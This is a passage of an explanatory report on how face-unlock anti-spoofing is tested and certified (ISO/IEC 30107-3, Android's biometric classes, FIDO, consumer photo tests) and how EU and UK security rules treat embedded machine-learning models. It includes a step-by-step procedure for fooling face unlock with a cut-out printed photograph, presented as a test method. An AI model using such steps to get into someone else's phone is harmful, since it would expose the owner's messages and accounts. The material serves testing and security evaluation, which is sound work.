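Testers attack face and fingerprint unlocking with fakes and compare the success rate with a numerical limit. Few other uses of embedded models are tested this way. Laws and standards for other connected products mostly cover general security measures such as passwords and updates, and few mention machine-learning models.

### Testing with copies of a face

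In a presentation attack, someone presents a sensor with a copy of another person's face, finger or voice, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a recording. Testers group similar copies into species, so all printed photographs form one species and all 3D-printed masks another. A mechanism meant to recognise these copies is a kind of input detector.

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test such a detector. Testers present copies and genuine faces, then report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of copies that the detector accepts as genuine, reported separately for each species of copy. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine faces that the detector rejects, which is its false-positive rate. The standard sets no pass mark, so whoever certifies the product has to choose one.

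Testers can usually see only whether a phone has unlocked. A companion standard for phones therefore covers what BSI's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* calls "closed systems with no access to internal results". Testers count how often a copy of the owner's face unlocks the phone, which happens only if the detector misses the copy and the matching model accepts it as the owner's face.

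The result also depends on how much time and skill the testers are allowed to use. The testing company iBeta offers three levels. At the first, testers use simple, readily available methods and spend at most eight hours on each attack instrument, according to iBeta's *Cyberware PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025). At the second, they use mid-level methods for up to 24 hours, according to its *ETC PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025). At both levels, the people whose faces they copy cooperate and supply high-quality pictures, help that a thief cannot normally count on.

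### Android's three classes

The usual error rates of a biometric model describe how it handles random inputs. They reveal little about its resistance to an active attacker, as the Android Developers Blog (2018) explained when Google added measurements based on attacks. The main one is the spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts in which a copy unlocks the device. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives these upper limits:

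| Class | All copies combined | Simple copies (level A) | Harder copies (level B) | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | Unlocking the screen; confirming identity in apps, including access to their protected keys |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | Unlocking the screen; confirming identity in apps, without access to those keys |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Unlocking the screen only |

According to *Information About Evaluations* (Bhattacharjee, 2025), a guide from an accredited Swiss laboratory, level A copies take less than a day to make and need no special skill, while level B copies may take up to three days. Classes 2 and 3 also require a secure path from the sensor to the decision, so that an attacker who controls the operating system cannot read the raw biometric data or insert false data. Android's published list of changes for version 16 includes none to the section on biometric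 sensors.

To test face unlock with a printed photograph, testers follow these steps:

1. Enrol a real person's face in bright light.
2. Print a high-quality photograph of that face, cut it out, bend it at the cheeks and cut holes for the tester's eyes.
3. Hold it in front of the phone and move it up, down, left and right in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably.
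4. Make at least ten attempts from that position.
5. Repeat with at least ten people, and divide the number of successful attempts by the total.

This test is harder than one with a photograph held at a fixed angle, because testers first search for the best position. But the combined limit can hide a weakness to one species of attack. Suppose testers make 100 attempts with each of three species: printed photographs, photographs on a screen and videos on a screen. If 21 of the printed photographs succeed and no other attempts do, the combined rate is 7 per cent. The phone can still meet the Class 3 limits, because the binding limit for any single species is 40 per cent. Android strongly recommends a limit of 7 per cent for each species but does not require it. A report under ISO/IEC 30107-3 would show the 21 per cent rate for printed photographs.

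The test also leaves out most of the attacks described in earlier sections. Android states that the test mainly covers copies of the owner's face, not computed patterns or lights that might make the model accept a stranger. A phone can therefore reach Class 3 without being tested against adversarial examples.

### How many attempts a limit of 7 per cent requires

Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points and, to achieve it, 385 attempts for each of ten people. At 30 seconds per attempt, this takes about 32 hours. The number comes from a standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval:

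attempts = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the expected success rate. Android's figure is based on the worst case, p = 0.5. With p = 0.07, the formula gives about 100 attempts, which equals the minimum of ten people with ten attempts each.

A margin of 5 points is wide compared with a limit of 7 per cent. If 7 of 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could be between about 2 and 12 per cent. A phone with a true rate of 10 per cent would have about a one in five chance of recording 7 or fewer successful attempts in 100.

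To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate of attacks is below 7 per cent, testers need 42 attempts if none succeeds (the rule of three gives about 43). If they make 100 attempts, no more than two may succeed. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed, they need about 480.

These numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts with the same photograph tend to give the same result. Suppose testers try photographs of ten people, ten times each, and one person's photograph always unlocks the phone while the other nine never do. The score is 10 out of 100, but the testers have learned little more than that one person in ten was vulnerable. That result is compatible with a true share of vulnerable people from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Testing more people would narrow this range more than repeating attempts with the same photographs.

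Some critics consider the limit too lax. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* cites the view that strong protection should mean a rate nearer 1 per cent. To support that lower limit, testers would need about seven times as many attack attempts, with none succeeding.

A thief can also try more than once, though Android requires a PIN or password after three failed attempts in Classes 1 and 2. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts would succeed is 49 per cent. At 30 per cent per attempt, it is 66 per cent.

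The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, takes retries into account, which makes its 7 per cent limit considerably stricter than Android's. Its certification has limits of 7 or 15 per cent, depending on the level, but Bhattacharjee explains that testers count a series of attempts, typically up to five, as one result. If the attempts are independent, a device with a 7 per cent rate per attempt would fail about 30 per cent of five-attempt series, and would need a rate of about 1.4 per cent per attempt to stay within the 7 per cent limit.

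Two more features of FIDO's face test match recommendations from earlier sections. The laboratory uses 14 types of copy and designs four of them for the product's particular technology, using information from the manufacturer. This brings the test closer to an adaptive attack. The laboratory also runs a software version of the system on a computer and checks that its scores match the device's, which is a simple form of differential testing.

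### Why a phone can fail a photograph test and still be on sale

The UK consumer association Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them, or 64 per cent, with a printed photograph. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* puts the yearly failure rate at 53 per cent in 2023, 72 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that a Dutch association fooled 92 of 133 phones on sale with a photograph, or 69 per cent, up from 43 per cent three years earlier.

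The two associations tested some of the same models, including the OnePlus 15, so their results overlap. They chose which models to test and did not weight them by sales, so neither figure is the share of phones in use that a photograph can unlock. For example, many people own iPhones, which passed both tests.

Such phones can be sold mainly because Class 1 exists. Android's *Biometrics* confirms that all three classes may unlock the screen. Fairphone told Which? that its face unlock belongs to Class 1 and that Android blocks the feature in financial apps. Honor and Motorola also described their simpler systems as a convenience. Someone who unlocks the phone with a photograph can still read messages and emails, and may be able to use the email account to reset other passwords.

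The consumer tests also measure something different from Android's. Which? reports whether a photograph could easily fool a phone, but gives no success rate for each model. If 7 per cent of attempts fool a phone, ten independent attempts have a 52 per cent chance of fooling it at least once. A phone could therefore meet Android's limit for Class 3 and still fail a test that allows no successful attempts.

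Most of the phones that failed use an ordinary camera that takes a flat picture, while Apple's Face ID measures depth by projecting thousands of invisible dots. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 don't measure depth but still reach Class 3, which Speight attributes to more advanced machine learning. Better models can therefore provide much of the protection without an extra sensor.

Makers can also warn customers. Which? refuses to recommend a vulnerable phone unless a clear notice during set-up warns about photographs or people who look like the owner. Xiaomi gave such a notice on 26 vulnerable phones. The Dutch association considers warnings insufficient and wants makers to offer secure face unlock or none. A warning helps an owner choose a PIN instead only if the owner reads it and believes the risk is real.

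### What the general rules require for an embedded model

Europe has two technical standards for the security of connected products, EN 303 645 and EN 18031, and two relevant laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The United Kingdom has a product-security law and a voluntary code for AI systems. The standards body ETSI based a European standard, EN 304 223, on that code.

| Rule | Attack detection | Model validation | Penetration testing | Who checks |
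|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645 | Alert after a software change, recommended | Secure boot, recommended | No | Maker, or a laboratory it hires |
| EN 18031 | Network attacks, on network equipment only | Only that updates are authentic | Tests of named security functions | Maker, or an outside body in some cases |
| UK product-security law | No | No | No | Maker |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Recording of relevant changes | Integrity of programs and settings | Regular security tests, method left open | Maker for most products |
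| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, where appropriate, for high-risk systems | Accuracy and robustness | Not by name | Maker or an outside body |
| UK AI code and EN 304 223 | Monitoring | Testing before release | Independent testers, recommended | Voluntary |

EN 303 645 distinguishes requirements, which contain "shall", from recommendations, which contain "should". A device "should verify its software using secure boot mechanisms" and should alert someone if it detects an unauthorised change. A maker who leaves out a recommendation has to record the reason. A maker could follow both recommendations and still verify only the operating system, leaving the model or its thresholds in an editable file. The standard also requires devices to validate their input data, but this means rejecting malformed data. It would not stop someone from holding a picture of a dog in front of a doorbell camera, because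 the resulting image is well-formed.

Manufacturers can use EN 18031 to help meet the EU's security requirements for internet-connected radio equipment, which have applied since 1 August 2025 and cover most devices with Wi-Fi. Its tests check functions such as access control, updates and secure storage. A manufacturer that applies the standard fully can usually assess its own product, but it needs an outside body to do the assessment if it departs from the standard or lets customers use the device without a password.

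The UK law has applied since 29 April 2024 and has three requirements. Passwords must be "unique per product" or chosen by the user, the maker must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and the maker must state how long it will provide updates. The maker declares its own compliance. None of the requirements covers what a model does or how it responds to an attack.

In *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT*, a survey for the UK government's technology department (DSIT), 81 per cent of manufacturers reported preparing a self-declaration or self-assessment and 52 per cent reported a third-party assessment. Only 33 firms took part, between November 2023 and April 2024. The published percentages fit 31 answers to this question, so the 52 per cent would be 16 firms. Even if these firms were a random sample, the true share with a third-party assessment could be anywhere from about a third to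 70 per cent. They were probably more diligent than average, since most of the firms DSIT hoped to reach did not respond. More importantly, the assessments concerned the three requirements above, all of which an outside assessor could confirm without running the model.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a data connection, except medical devices, which have their own rules. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and the full product requirements start in December 2027.

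Those requirements include protecting the integrity of data, programs and configuration against unauthorised changes, and the product has to "report on corruptions". This is the closest the general rules for connected products come to requiring the integrity checks described earlier. A model's weights are data and its thresholds are configuration, so the duty should cover both, but makers can choose the method. Makers also have to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. A penetration test would be one way to do this, but the Act does not specifically require one.

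Who checks the product depends on its class:

- Most products belong to the default class, and their makers may assess them themselves.
- Class I of the "important" products includes smart-home assistants, door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and many health-tracking wearables. Their makers may assess them themselves only if they fully apply a recognised standard or certification scheme that covers the requirements. Otherwise they need a third party.
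- Class II includes firewalls and tamper-resistant microcontrollers, and requires a third party.
- A short list of critical products, such as smartcards, may need a certificate under a European scheme.

A home security camera receives more scrutiny than a smart kettle. But an assessor who follows a general standard could approve a camera without testing whether a printed picture can stop it from detecting a visitor.

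Before the reporting duties began, companies mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*). They must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem. Many firms may not be ready. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by Greenbone, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, cites a survey in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act.

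The duty to report an exploited vulnerability applies only when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. Someone who steals a model by extracting it from a phone he bought owns the phone, so he has the owner's permission. RSAC's attack on Apple's language model would probably not have qualified either, since RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used it against real users. A maker can report only attacks it knows about, so a printed pattern that keeps a camera from sending an alert would normally go unreported. The reporting duty would work better for embedded models if the devices could detect attacks, but it doesn't require them to.

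### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must include "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires makers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which means setting the pass mark in advance.

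Few consumer devices count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes verification, in which a system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. That exclusion covers ordinary face unlock, so Article 15 does not apply to the phones that failed the photograph tests. A camera that recognises visitors without their involvement is harder to classify, because it comes closer to the Act's definition of remote biometric identification. A model can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs a third-party assessment, such as some medical wearables.

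These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for models in regulated products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that act's security requirements generally counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The maker's risk assessment must then consider attacks on the model, but the accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

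### The UK code and the standard built on it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, comes closest to covering all three kinds of protection. Developers are to make sure released models have been "tested as part of a security assessment process", preferably with help from independent testers. Operators are to keep logs and analyse them for anomalies and security breaches.

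According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, ETSI turned the code into a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions. ETSI then turned it into the European standard EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies to systems with deep neural networks, which would include a camera's person detector. Principle 9 covers testing and evaluation, and principle 12 covers monitoring the system's behaviour. A separate document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

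National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw conflicting standards, but adoption does not oblige a device maker to use it. The principles also contain no numerical limit like Android's 7 per cent, so two makers could run very different tests and both claim to have tested their models appropriately.

Monitoring is the hardest part to apply to a device in someone's home, because the maker normally sees none of the model's inputs or outputs and has no logs to analyse unless the device collects them.

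### General device rules or tests of the model

The strongest argument for general rules is the record of actual flaws. The flaws in the Wyze cameras and the DJI and Shark vacuums gave attackers far more than a printed picture would. Requirements for access control, signed software and prompt repairs address such flaws and also make it harder to replace a model or edit its thresholds. An assessor can apply the same requirements to a kettle and a camera, without needing a new test for every model.

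A camera could satisfy every general security rule and still fail to detect a person holding a picture designed to fool it. Passwords and signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker only has to show the picture to the camera. Face unlock shows that testing a model's response is feasible and that products differ widely. Without such a test, a buyer could not distinguish a Pixel's face unlock, which uses flat images, from a system that a photograph can fool.

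Face unlock is easy to test, however, because the attacker's aim is clear, every attempt ends in success or failure, and the copies come from a short list. A person detector has to work at many distances and angles, in rain and at night, and an attacker can choose among countless patterns. A fixed set of test pictures would also go out of date, and makers could tune their models to it. Testers could avoid this by mixing standard attacks with attacks designed for the product, as FIDO does with its copies, but the test would then be less uniform.

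It would be sensible to apply general rules to every connected device and reserve model tests for products in which a model's mistake gives an attacker something valuable, such as face unlock, door locks, burglar alarms and banks' liveness checks. Failing these tests should also have consequences. Android tests face unlock and puts weak versions in Class 1, which keeps them out of banking apps but still lets them unlock the screen.

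### What a certificate shows, and what buyers may infer

A certificate or test letter shows that a particular version met stated requirements in a particular test. iBeta's first-level letter, for example, names version 1.0.0.0 of a liveness app on a Google Pixel 3a running Android 12, connected to the app's cloud component. The same app may perform differently on another phone because the camera is different. Android's guidance recommends testing on the actual device for this reason.

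Buyers may also overestimate how much an outsider has checked. Bhattacharjee explains that for Android's classes, the laboratory measures only the spoof acceptance rate, while the maker reports how often the system rejects its owner or accepts a random stranger. The laboratory writes a report, and Google decides on certification. Makers put the CE mark on goods sold in the EU, and for most connected products it is based on the maker's own declaration.

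Products with the same label can also differ in security. A phone with a spoof acceptance rate of 0.5 per cent and one with 7 per cent both belong to Class 3, and confidentiality agreements prevent laboratories from discussing the details of Android tests. Owners can get some indication from banking apps because most in the UK, according to Speight, recognise low-security face unlock and demand a fingerprint or PIN instead. If the app accepts the owner's face through the phone's own unlocking system, the phone probably meets a higher standard than Class 1, though this does not show whether it resists computed patterns.

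If an update replaces a phone's matching model, the spoof acceptance rate measured before the update no longer describes that phone. FIDO requires makers to document the changes needed to build a certified component into a finished product, and the laboratory assesses how those changes might affect its performance. A buyer who sees only a logo on the box doesn't have this document and can't tell whether the phone's current model is the one the laboratory tested.
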